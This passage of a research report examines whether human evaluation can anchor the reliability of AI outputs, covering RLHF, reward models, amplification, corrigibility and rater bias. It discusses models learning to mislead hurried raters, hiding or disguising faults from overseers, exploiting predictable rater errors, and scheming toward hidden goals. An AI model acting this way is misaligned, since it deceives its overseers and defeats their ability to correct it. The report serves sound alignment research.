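# Can human evaluation make AI outputs reliable when groups err and can be manipulated?

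## What human evaluation does in AI systems, and what an anchor would have to do

Human evaluation is any human judgement of an AI output that someone uses to train, select, approve or correct the system. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on it heavily because, for most requests, nobody can write down in advance a formula for a good answer. But people make mistakes, often the same ones as each other, and some people gain when others judge wrongly. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the reliability of AI outputs can ultimately rest on human judgement.

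*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests whether training a model on human approval makes it more accurate or only more convincing. Raters have three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage they have never read, and they see a language model's fluent argument for one of the answers. The passage is about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,700 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so a rater will probably skim, look for the lines the argument cites, and accept the argument if they seem to fit.

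### Where a verdict like hers goes

Human judgement shapes a model before any rater sees its answers. Developers first train the model on a vast collection of text, then on examples of good answers that people have written. Writing these examples is slow and requires people who can do the task themselves. Picking the better of two outputs is quicker and requires only the ability to recognise good work, so developers collect these pairwise preferences in bulk.

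Developers usually turn those preferences into behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. First, people assess outputs. Second, developers use those assessments to train a reward model to predict the rating a new output would get. Third, they train the chatbot itself (the "policy") to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The method took its present form in 2017. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then set out a research programme for building agents that act as their users intend, centred on learning a reward function from users' feedback.

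Policy training needs scores for far more outputs than anyone could pay people to read, so a reward model learns from human ratings and supplies those scores. The rater's three-minute verdict therefore helps to score answers to questions she never saw.

People judge AI systems again after training. Auditors examine finished systems for faults, and users rate them. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type in a prompt, read the outputs of two models and vote for the better one. Developers use these votes to compare models and to train reward models, so the same vote can influence both which system is selected and how another is trained.

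When the system is an agent that runs code or sends messages by itself, someone may have to approve its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects automated filters to do the first sorting and a person to confirm any costly response to an alarm. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, says that nearly everything such an auditor sees will be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. It adds that auditors of AI research work may often not know the code they are reviewing. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage of this pipeline and complain that its cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined".

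### How preferences become a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in another form in 1952. Give every output a number r. Then the probability that a rater picks output A over output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the two outputs have equal scores, raters are expected to pick A 50% of the time. That rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

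This is a sensible way to fit a scale to many comparisons, but it assumes a lot about the raters, starting with the assumption that one scale fits them all. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The best fit is a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if every rater were unsure and chose A 60% of the time, so the gap can't be used to tell whether raters firmly disagree with each other or are each undecided.

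The formula also uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every r changes no probability. A comparison can therefore show that A beats B but not that both are wrong.

The most consequential assumption is that raters don't share a bias, such as a preference for polished writing. Write the reward as r = q + s, where q comes from being correct and s from sounding good. Suppose a correct but plainly worded answer has q = 1 and s = 0, and a wrong but polished one has q = 0 and s = 1.5. Raters will then choose the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), about 38%. A million more comparisons would estimate that probability very precisely, but they wouldn't separate q from s, so the reward model would still learn only the sum.

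### Correct, judged correct, predicted to be judged correct

*Correctness* is whether the output is right, *human judgement* is what people conclude when they look at it, and *predicted judgement* is what the reward model predicts they will conclude. Wen and colleagues distinguish the same three quantities, which they call oracle reward, human reward and proxy reward. RLHF directly optimises only predicted judgement, so the other two improve only to the extent that they rise with it.

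The gap between predicted and human judgement is easier to find than the gap between human judgement and correctness. A developer can find the first by showing the outputs to people. Wen and colleagues recall a summarising model from 2017 that learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries, by producing barely readable text. Any reader could see the problem and discard the summary. But when human judgement is incorrect, showing the output to more people of the same sort, under the same conditions, mostly produces the same verdict.

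In the reading task, three to five people had worked on each question without a time limit, and their votes determined the right answer. Correctness there was itself a human judgement, made under better conditions. In a companion task on computer programs, a program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average, which a machine ran but people had designed.

### The anchor

An anchor is the source of correction that finally settles whether an output is right, and people test every other check against it. In the reading task, the untimed readers are the anchor. The hurried rater is a faster check that people can test against them, and the reward model is faster still.

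An anchor has to be more accurate than what it corrects, on the questions that matter, at the time somebody uses it. A judge who is right most of the time can fail this requirement. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a system is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the judge is wrong on 19% of questions (0.20 × 0.95), and only the system is wrong on 4% (0.80 × 0.05). Changing the system's answer to match the judge's would therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one in more than four out of five disagreements.

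Somebody also has to know how good the anchor is, which means measuring it against something else that itself needs checking. The checking stops when people have no better evidence to use. The anchor must also stay accurate once models are trained on it. Wen and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to get worse once people make it a target. Approval may track correctness well enough before training, but less well in a model that has been trained on approval.

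Experts working without time limits are too expensive to judge everything a model produces. In practice, evaluators therefore mostly use an anchor on samples, to learn how far they can trust the cheaper checks.

### Reliable and benign

A system is *reliable* if it is correct at a known and high rate on the questions people use it for. The rate must be known because a doctor cannot decide whether to double-check a medical chatbot if nobody has measured its accuracy, even if it is right 97% of the time. It must also be measured on the relevant questions, since a high score on school chemistry does not establish how accurate the chatbot is about drug interactions.

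A system is *benign* if it does not work against the interests of the people it serves, even where its output is mistaken. A system can be reliable without being benign, and the reverse. A pensions chatbot that quotes every figure correctly but mentions only the funds that pay its owner a commission would be reliable but not benign. A dosage calculator that confuses milligrams with micrograms because of a programming error would be benign, even though the error could kill someone.

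In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an agent benign if it "optimizes in accordance with our preferences". This definition concerns what an agent pursues, and it requires more than the absence of harm. It also refers to preferences, whereas the definition above refers to interests. The difference matters for flattery, because a user may enjoy hearing that her business plan is sound and still have an interest in learning that it isn't. Christiano found the concept slippery and concluded that he should have argued for corrigibility instead, meaning that a system helps people notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Like this report, he treats reliability as a separate problem, and he acknowledges that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against reliability failures.

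Christiano also thinks that the benign part is easier to get from human judgement. He argues that a system doesn't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that she does not want it to lie to her. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on alignment, finds this view of what is easy too anthropocentric. Even if Christiano is right, his argument is about predicting how people would react to a course of action if it were described to them, including any manipulation it involved. The rater with three minutes sees only the answer and its argument, and must work out for herself whether they mislead.

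### Fact and value

Some disagreements among raters are not errors. Raters may split 60–40 on whether a chatbot should joke about religion without any of them being mistaken, and the split is then information about the raters. Whether the captain in a story survives the shipwreck, by contrast, has an answer regardless of what raters think. Voudouris and colleagues therefore list biased judgement and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. AISI defines its problem so that outputs have a quality that someone could in principle know, even if no rater can see it immediately.

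González Barman and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw the line so cleanly. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they argue that values enter when people decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept a claim. They have a point, since how much evidence a mushroom guide needs before listing a species as edible depends on how bad poisoning is. But values only help set the threshold for answering; they don't change whether the mushroom is poisonous. Reliability in the sense defined above requires such a fact, so the dispute over anchors is mainly about questions of fact.

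### How judges go wrong

On such questions, human judgement can fail through *random error*, meaning mistakes that differ from judge to judge. One hurried rater might overlook the decisive paragraph, and another might misread a date. Such mistakes tend to cancel out when someone combines the judgements of, say, twenty people.

*Shared error*, the s in the formula, remains in the score however many comparisons are added, because many judges lean the same way. González Barman and colleagues give the example of scientific questions, where raters may prefer short, simple answers and so teach a model to simplify until it misleads. Wen and colleagues cite evidence of raters approving flawed answers that were verbose or assertive. If raters favour brevity in one setting and length in another, a developer cannot apply a standard correction, and someone has to find the direction of the bias for each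 task.

*Strategic distortion* is misreporting, selective reporting or pressure by someone who gains if others judge wrongly. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer an accurate answer about a food supplement to a flattering one, but the manufacturer supplies a fifth of all votes, all for the flattering answer. The accurate answer then loses with 48% of the vote (0.8 × 0.6). Nobody could tell from the tally alone whether the flattering answer won because of the manufacturer's votes or because honest raters preferred its polish.

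Legislators count on human judgement as well. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, as something overseers should remain aware of, but it sets no accuracy rate for them to reach. Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that part will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The amendment kept the requirement that organisations using high-risk systems make sure their overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's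 *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

People disagree about where the anchor should lie. Some hold that human judgement can serve as the anchor if people organise it well, with independent judges, enough time, and perhaps help from AI systems that argue opposite sides in front of them. Others hold that systems trained on human judgement inherit its errors, and that better organisation removes only some of them. A third group would put the final check outside human opinion, in outcomes such as whether a forecast comes true, or in whether a system's answers are consistent with one another.

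## The case that well-organised human judgement can be the anchor

Defenders of human judgement as the anchor argue that fallible people can settle questions dependably if someone organises their work well. None of them thinks that a rater who has three minutes and hasn't read the passage is good enough. Their four arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

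### Checking is often easier than producing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues assumed that people can evaluate the results of many tasks more easily than they can do the tasks. The argument runs:

1. On many tasks, people can recognise a correct output with less effort or skill than they would need to produce one.
2. Developers can train and select a system using only people's verdicts on its outputs.
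3. So people can supervise systems that do these tasks better than they could themselves.

P. C. Mahalanobis once gave the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find x and the number of houses. The answer is 288 houses, with x at number 204. Finding it takes some theory or a lot of patience, but confirming it takes only two sums. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288. Confirming that no other answer exists is harder, because the checker must try the other 450 street lengths or know the theory.

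Some AI outputs contain nearly everything a person needs to check them. A reader can follow a mathematical proof line by line. If a chatbot quotes a court judgment and gives the paragraph number, she can open the judgment and compare the words. She has to read further to find out whether the court was stating its own view or one party's.

Forecasts are harder to check. If a chatbot predicts that a ferry company will go bankrupt within two years, a reader can examine the reasoning today, but she has to wait to learn whether the prediction was right. A literature review can also be hard to check. She can look up every study it cites, but its worst fault may be a study it leaves out, and to find that she would have to search the literature again, which is most of the work of writing the review. Even when checking an output is easier than producing it, checking may take more time than raters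 have, as it would have for the raters in Wen and colleagues' study.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge well unaided. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that such methods would enable average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to evaluate new research in string theory. He thinks evaluation is especially hard for research that resembles philosophy or futurism, where the human track record also looks worse to him. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human approval does not indicate correctness, are common throughout AI alignment research.

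Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and says that most real evaluation mixes the two. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still look at the surgeon's training and record. Judging the process extends the argument to some outputs that nobody can check directly, but only if people could check earlier outputs from the same process and those cases resembled the present one.

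### Splitting a question among many people

When a task is too large for anyone to check whole, people might still check it in pieces. Paul Christiano's proposal for doing this is *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Its premises are:

1. People answer some questions reliably if the questions are small enough.
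2. A person can split a hard question into smaller ones and combine the answers.
3. A model can learn to imitate a person who has helpers, accurately enough to serve as a helper in the next round.
4. So repeated rounds can produce a model that answers hard questions by steps that people could have judged.

Developers start with a weak model that imitates how a person answers small questions. They then give the person a harder question. In the first step, called amplification, she writes sub-questions, sends them to copies of the model and combines their answers. In the second step, called distillation, developers train the model to give the combined answer in one go. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the person takes on harder questions still. If she uses five copies each time, the model stands in for 6 small acts of judgement after one round (her own and five others), 31 after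 two and 156 after three.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program, rather than a person, split each problem into smaller ones. The loop worked, but the experiment did not test whether people can split the questions that matter to them.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the process, with unlimited rounds and perfect imitation. A person answers a question and may put sub-questions to copies of herself, who may consult further copies, and so on, forming a tree.

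Suppose a chatbot claims that a bridge's owner knew about corrosion before the bridge collapsed, and the evidence is in a 400-page inquiry report. Each person in the tree has fifteen minutes. The woman at the top can't read the report in that time, so she asks one copy of herself when the bridge collapsed and another how the owner first learned of the corrosion. The first copy finds the date of the collapse, 9 June, in the report's opening summary. The second can't read the whole report either, so she gives ten pages to each of forty more copies and asks them for any warning about corrosion, with its date, sender and recipient. Three of them find letters, the earliest of which is from an inspector to the owner and dated 3 March. The woman at the top concludes that the report supports the claim, although nobody has read more than ten pages.

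Her conclusion can depend on a single node. If the reader of the decisive page copies the date as 3 July, and the other two letters are from after the collapse, her verdict reverses. AISI says scalable oversight methods depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the inputs should not drastically change the output. It has called for experiments with people to test how much such changes matter in practice.

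Some questions also stop making sense when divided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which delegating subtasks helped people with factual and reading questions that split cleanly, but failed completely when the task was to detect deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

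In Christiano's scheme, a person decides how to split the question. Shi and colleagues tried a version in which a model splits the task, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. This suggests that little of a person's own judgement may remain when a model splits the task.

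Even when a question splits well into parts, small errors add up. Suppose thirteen people work in a tree, with one at the top, three below her and nine below them. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that nobody errs is 0.95^13, or about 51%.

Christiano's remedy is *reliability amplification*, which combines several fallible attempts into one that fails less often. In the simplest version, a committee of three answers each question by majority vote. The committee is wrong only if at least two members are, which happens 0.7% of the time. The chance that all thirteen committees are right therefore rises to 91%.

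That calculation requires errors to be independent, but in HCH everyone is a copy of the same person. Suppose the inquiry report also contains a January letter in which the inspector warns the owner of "section loss". Engineers use the phrase for metal lost to corrosion, but the woman in the tree doesn't know that. Any copy who reads the letter will miss the warning, and so would a committee of three hundred copies. If every copy is wrong on the same 2% of sub-questions, the chance that a thirteen-node tree makes no error can't exceed 0.98^13, or about 77%, however large the committees are. Christiano treated inputs on which the whole system fails as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

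*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that scalable oversight methods may not work because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, two letters that merely repeat an inspector's warning about corrosion add almost nothing to it, even though the three letters look like three warnings.

People have also questioned whether the tree could have as much knowledge as the system it judges. Christiano hoped that HCH could "epistemically dominate" any computation somewhat smaller than itself, meaning roughly that it would have whatever knowledge the computation contained. Alex Zhu, who wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, was not persuaded. Zhu's post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) uses Ramanujan as a test case. Ramanujan said that when he heard the street puzzle, he knew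 at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and he gave a solution to the whole class of such problems. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. Zhu accepts that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can verify such results, but he doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

One commenter replied that the tree would have to work out how a Ramanujan-like theorem prover operates and then copy its reasoning. Christiano had assumed that this would need only a fixed multiple of the prover's budget. The commenter thought the required budget could grow much faster, because understanding an opaque program may require new theory. Another reply was that the tree could reject any computation it can't understand within its budget, which would be safer but might mean rejecting the Ramanujan-like prover.

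Another comment on Zhu's post suggested that Ramanujan probably thought much as other great mathematicians do, so anyone who can imitate a Fields medallist should be able to imitate him. But then the intuition would come from the people in the tree rather than from splitting up the problem, so the result would depend on who those people are.

Zhu's objection is weaker against using the tree as an anchor than against using it to replace the system. People can check a theorem without knowing how anyone thought of it. The ferry forecast is harder to check, because the system may have detected a warning sign that never appears in its stated reasons.

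### Starting wrong and staying correctable

Splitting questions is meant to make the overseer right. Another argument allows her to be wrong at first, provided that she can change the system later. It comes from Christiano's essay *Corrigibility*:

1. Overseers want a system that tells them about its faults and lets them fix those faults.
2. A roughly correctable system acts on that wish, though imperfectly.
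3. Each correction makes the next one easier, because the overseers see more and meet less resistance.
4. So a system that starts close enough to correctable becomes more so.

Christiano describes a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes, meaning that the starting point doesn't need to be exact, just as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. One objection is that a misled overseer will steer the AI away from those outcomes, and some arithmetic helps show when that happens.

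Let x be the size of a system's fault, and let b be the size of fault at which the system looks right to its overseer. In each round she removes half of the difference she sees:

x_next = x − 0.5 (x − b)

If b is zero, the fault halves every round. If b is 4 and the fault starts at 10, it shrinks to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and settles at 4. If the fault starts at 1, her corrections increase it to 2.5, then 3.25, and it settles at 4 again, because she has trained the system to match her own mistake.

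The system may also affect what she sees. Suppose it hides a share k of its fault, so that b = kx. If k is 0.5, the fault still shrinks by a quarter each round. If k is 1, she sees nothing to correct. If the system makes the fault look like a merit, k is greater than 1 and every correction makes the fault worse. In these terms, Christiano claims that a roughly correctable system keeps k low because it tries to inform its overseer. If he is right, the fault shrinks each round, but the arithmetic can't show that training on human approval produces such a system.

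The post *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* reports an October 2025 keynote in which Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at AISI, described the same uncertainty. He said that nobody knows which of two possible worlds we are in. In "Basinland", alignment means steering training towards good basins. In "Adversaria", it is a security problem, with a system that works against its overseers.

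*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues against relying on approval for correction. If raters' judgement has already deteriorated, training on what they approve of would increasingly reward the conditions that make their oversight ineffective. The paper also notes that developers are moving towards feedback from AI systems, which makes human feedback less able to correct anything. It accepts approval as part of oversight only if someone audits it against independent measures of the overseers' performance. For instance, a developer could estimate how far b is from zero by planting known faults in a system's outputs and counting how many the overseers catch. Without such a check, an overseer can't tell whether a system has become more correctable or has learned what she overlooks.

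### Borrowing from science and courts

People were getting dependable answers out of unreliable colleagues long before anyone trained a chatbot. Defenders of human judgement reason from this as follows:

1. Scientists, judges and jurors are individually fallible, and some of them have interests in the outcome.
2. Science and the courts nevertheless reach dependable conclusions on many questions.
3. They do so largely through rules about who judges, what the judges see and who may object.
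4. Developers can give the people who evaluate AI outputs similar rules.

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), lists four conditions that a scientific community should meet: places to publish criticism, members who change their views in response, standards that everyone can appeal to, and enough equality that a good objection counts whoever makes it. In court, each side has a lawyer whose job is to find flaws in the other's case, the judge should have no stake in the result, and the losing party can often appeal. AISI describes representative democracy as a special case of weaker judges supervising a stronger agent.

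González Barman and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to RLHF. Drawing on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, they argue that a varied pool of raters has an epistemic advantage, because people with different backgrounds are less likely to share blind spots, and an ethical one, because developers hear from more of the people a system affects. If the bridge tree had included engineers, one might have recognised "section loss". A varied pool is therefore the natural answer to the objection that copies of one person make the same mistakes.

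However, adding an engineer helps only if her knowledge can affect the group's decision. In a committee of three, the two members who don't know the phrase would outvote her. If she can explain it to them before they vote, all three will probably get it right. This is why Longino asks for members who respond to criticism, and why a pool of raters who never talk to each other is a poor model of a scientific community. AISI wants to test whether alignment improves when raters discuss their preferences before rating, and it cites evidence that discussion can have large effects on a group's accuracy.

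Some evidence suggests that people add a kind of variety that more AI systems would not. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Committees of three people without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for the model Claude Sonnet. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse on 15.5%. People's errors were also less correlated with models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

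Someone who always knew which source to believe would have reached 78.0%. Nobody has found a way to do that reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations of automatic rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration afterwards, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone. The people in this study knew things the model didn't, so their judgement was valuable, but the rules for using it lost most of that value.

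The incentives of science are harder to copy than its committees. A scientist can build a reputation by exposing a famous colleague's mistake, whereas Shi and colleagues' raters earned $15 for a session of about an hour. Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts, is one attempt to build a safeguard into software. It favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

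A sceptic can also question how much of the credit belongs to judgement. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Criticism from other physicists prompted the team to keep looking, but physical evidence settled the matter. The team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable, and ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, measured a speed consistent with that of light. Judgement has done worse in some court cases. The Innocence Project counted 375 people in the United States whom DNA evidence cleared between 1989 and 2020, after trial and appeal had failed to catch the errors in their convictions. Mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in 69% of the cases.

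Defenders can answer that people designed the DNA tests, argued over their reliability and persuaded judges to accept them. That is true, but choosing and interpreting evidence is a smaller role for human judgement than settling the question by opinion. Most people who rate chatbots also have no comparable laboratory test to check their judgements against.

### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

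The most direct recent statement of this position is *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris and colleagues. They argue that alignment is largely a human problem and that the cognitive and social sciences have a major part in solving it. Delegating work to other people is tolerably safe, they say, because social norms and institutions constrain them, but AI systems face no such constraints. They want to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more work, and more of it beyond unaided human expertise. They propose research on five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, and they struggle both to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances and to verify work beyond their expertise. The experiments in the agenda of AISI, where Voudouris, Irving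 and Summerfield work, suggest what this research might involve.

Biases in judgement are the best studied. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, that the first number people see can skew their estimates, and that people often stop searching once they find something acceptable. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to ratings of open-ended text. AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident ratings and less to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

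More accurate raters would still disagree about contested values, so these need a different remedy. A post on *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people are by definition more accurate than AI systems about human values, and that developers will have to keep consulting people because those values change. This argument secures a role for human judgement on questions of value, but not on questions of fact.

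Part of the problem of scarce attention is deciding how to allocate it. AISI notes that a rater should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, because extra time changes little in either case, and asks whether people do this. AISI's agenda has no experiment aimed directly at counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether an agent that asked permission would have asked if nobody had been watching. Its closest proposal is to let raters question the model and see whether they ask the most informative questions.

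AISI says that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence or crispness, and it asks whether similar signals exist for AI models when raters lack the expertise to verify an output. It also asks whether raters with weaker AI assistants ignore them or follow them uncritically. Money and better procedures could ease several of the other bottlenecks by providing more raters, from a wider pool, and longer sessions. But the gap in expertise grows with every improvement in the systems, and models can learn to imitate tone and confidence.

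## The case that human judgement passes on its own errors

Sceptics can grant most of what defenders claim for committees, courts and longer sessions. They object that well-organised people still make some errors together, and that training on approval leads a model towards those errors. Step by step:

1. People share some of their errors.
2. Communities spread these errors and defend them against correction.
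3. People who gain when others judge wrongly add more.
4. Training on human judgement searches for whatever people approve of.
5. So AI outputs inherit people's errors, and training favours the errors that people are worst at noticing.

Suppose many raters believe a herbal tea cleans the liver. Their friends believe it too, and the company that sells the tea pays people to praise it online. A chatbot that recommends the tea gets better ratings than one that explains that the liver needs no cleaning. A chatbot trained on these ratings can learn to recommend the tea even if every rater is careful and honest.

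The conclusion requires only that evaluators share an error and that the AI is trained on their approval. Communities and interested parties matter because they affect how large that error is and how long it lasts.

Evidence can help to test each premise. The claim that people share errors matters less if most errors cancel when many judgements are combined. The claims about communities and interested parties depend on whether groups still find the truth when some members mislead the others, and on whether anyone can protect ratings and sources from manipulation. Experiments that train models on approval test whether this training favours convincing errors. The conclusion would be weaker if help from AI made human judges more accurate, and stronger if AI systems changed the opinions people use to judge them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) calls such a change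 "performative target shift".

Training on human ratings might favour the errors that people miss. Suppose a model's answers contain 200 errors. Half are blunders, of which raters catch 90%, and half fit what the raters already believe, of which they catch 10%. If training removes every error they catch, 10 blunders and 90 believable errors remain, half the original total. But if raters check the model again and catch each kind at the same rate as before, they will find only 18 errors, down from 100. Anyone who counts only the errors that raters find will think that errors have fallen by 82%, when they have fallen by 50%.

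### Errors that a model can learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model will learn its raters' errors because those errors follow patterns. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he wrote in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he calls them "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model can learn to predict such errors, unlike random ones.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong in each pair. In 900 pairs, they choose the right answer 95% of the time. In the other 100, the wrong answer cites a study that no rater opens, and raters choose the wrong answer 80% of the time. A reward model that always predicts raters will choose the right answer will be correct about 875 of the 1,000 choices. If it instead predicts that they will choose the wrong answer when that answer cites a study, it will be correct about 935. Training rewards accurate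 prediction, so it pushes the reward model to favour wrong answers with citations.

Yudkowsky concludes that the more faithfully a system learns from human feedback, the more faithfully it learns people's mistakes about what they want. He contrasts this with learning about the world, where a false belief leads to wrong predictions and training can correct it. But if a system's objective fits the training cases and differs from what people want elsewhere, nothing in training exposes the difference.

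A developer can use the same regularity to correct the error. In the example, she could pay someone to open the citations in a sample of pairs, then measure the habit and adjust for it, but only if she already suspected it. Replacing many of the ratings with written principles, as some developers do, doesn't remove the difficulty. Großmann points out that the principles may also fail to capture what people intended, and that the model must still generalise from them to new situations.

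Yudkowsky holds that a system powerful enough to maximise its ratings perfectly would kill people, since it could get high ratings by deceiving its raters or replacing them. The argument about reliability does not require this prediction, since a reader can reject it and still accept that reward models learn raters' habits.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that leave people without good grounds for trusting them. If those arguments are right, a more varied pool of raters would still share this problem, though it would affect questions of value more than questions of fact.

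### Judgement in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, argues that people have safety problems much like those of AI systems. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data (distributional shift) and on inputs designed to fool them (adversarial examples). Dai sees no reason to think human values and judgement are immune to either. He suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small range of situations.

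In one of his examples, someone discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. She has to decide whether she may switch it off, and whether it matters if she saves the game first or if identical creatures are living in another copy. Human instincts did not develop in situations like this. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

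An AI system that defers to people in such situations can do harm while doing exactly what they ask. It might give them new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt. If they ask for help with a moral question, it might sincerely search for good arguments and find one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

People may also use AI to manipulate others deliberately, and Dai thinks attackers have the advantage. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted a belief, so an AI system can learn what works from many attempts. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

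One commenter thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly, and this has worked in conditions very different from those in which they evolved, whereas adversarial examples fool image classifiers with pictures very close to their training data. Dai agreed that instinct and explicit reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, for instance when people reason towards what they want to believe. He pointed to cults and conspiracy theories, where human persuaders have already defeated this check, and expected the check to do worse against more powerful persuaders.

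Paul Christiano, in a separate exchange with Dai, was more optimistic about defence, arguing that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If an attacker's AI drafts many messages and sends the most persuasive, an equally capable assistant can predict that message's effect and warn its user. The assistant doesn't see the discarded drafts, so at first it may not know whether the message is manipulative or just a good argument. Christiano expected it to notice after a few messages that the errors all pushed the same way. His defence is weaker against the philosophical arguments that concerned Dai, in which neither the user nor her assistant can find the error.

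Most of Dai's examples are about values, but persuasion affects factual judgement too. If a rater hasn't read a passage and accepts a fluent but false argument about it, she makes a factual mistake that better values wouldn't prevent.

As a remedy, Dai proposes making an AI system answer ultimately to *idealised humans*. He imagines detailed simulations of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody can manipulate them. The system's final goal would be whatever this group would conclude after enough reflection. Running the simulation would take too much computing power, so the system would start by learning from actual people instead. If something later corrupted those people's values, a capable enough system could stop relying on them and work out what the idealised group would want.

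One objection was that sheltered people lack knowledge that comes only from experience. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was acceptable for interrogating prisoners until he underwent it. Dai answered that the idealised people could choose to have such experiences when they were ready, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Another commenter noted that simulations based on inaccurate predictions of human behaviour might make worse decisions than real people. Commenters also discussed whether the simulated people might realise what they were and start acting in their own interest.

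A more serious difficulty is that Dai wants the system to resist any attempt by actual people to change its final goal, because they might already be corrupted. If developers made a mistake in specifying the idealised group, the system would resist their attempts to fix it. It would then lack the correctability that Christiano's basin of attraction argument depends on. People also can't ask the idealised group a question and compare its answer with the system's, so the group can't serve as an anchor in practice.

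### Research that looks right

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), by four AISI researchers including Geoffrey Irving, applies the sceptical argument to a plan for making future AI safe, in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. Each generation helps produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. An agent is *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. These estimates must be calibrated, so that among many agents given a 2% chance of scheming, about 2% are scheming.

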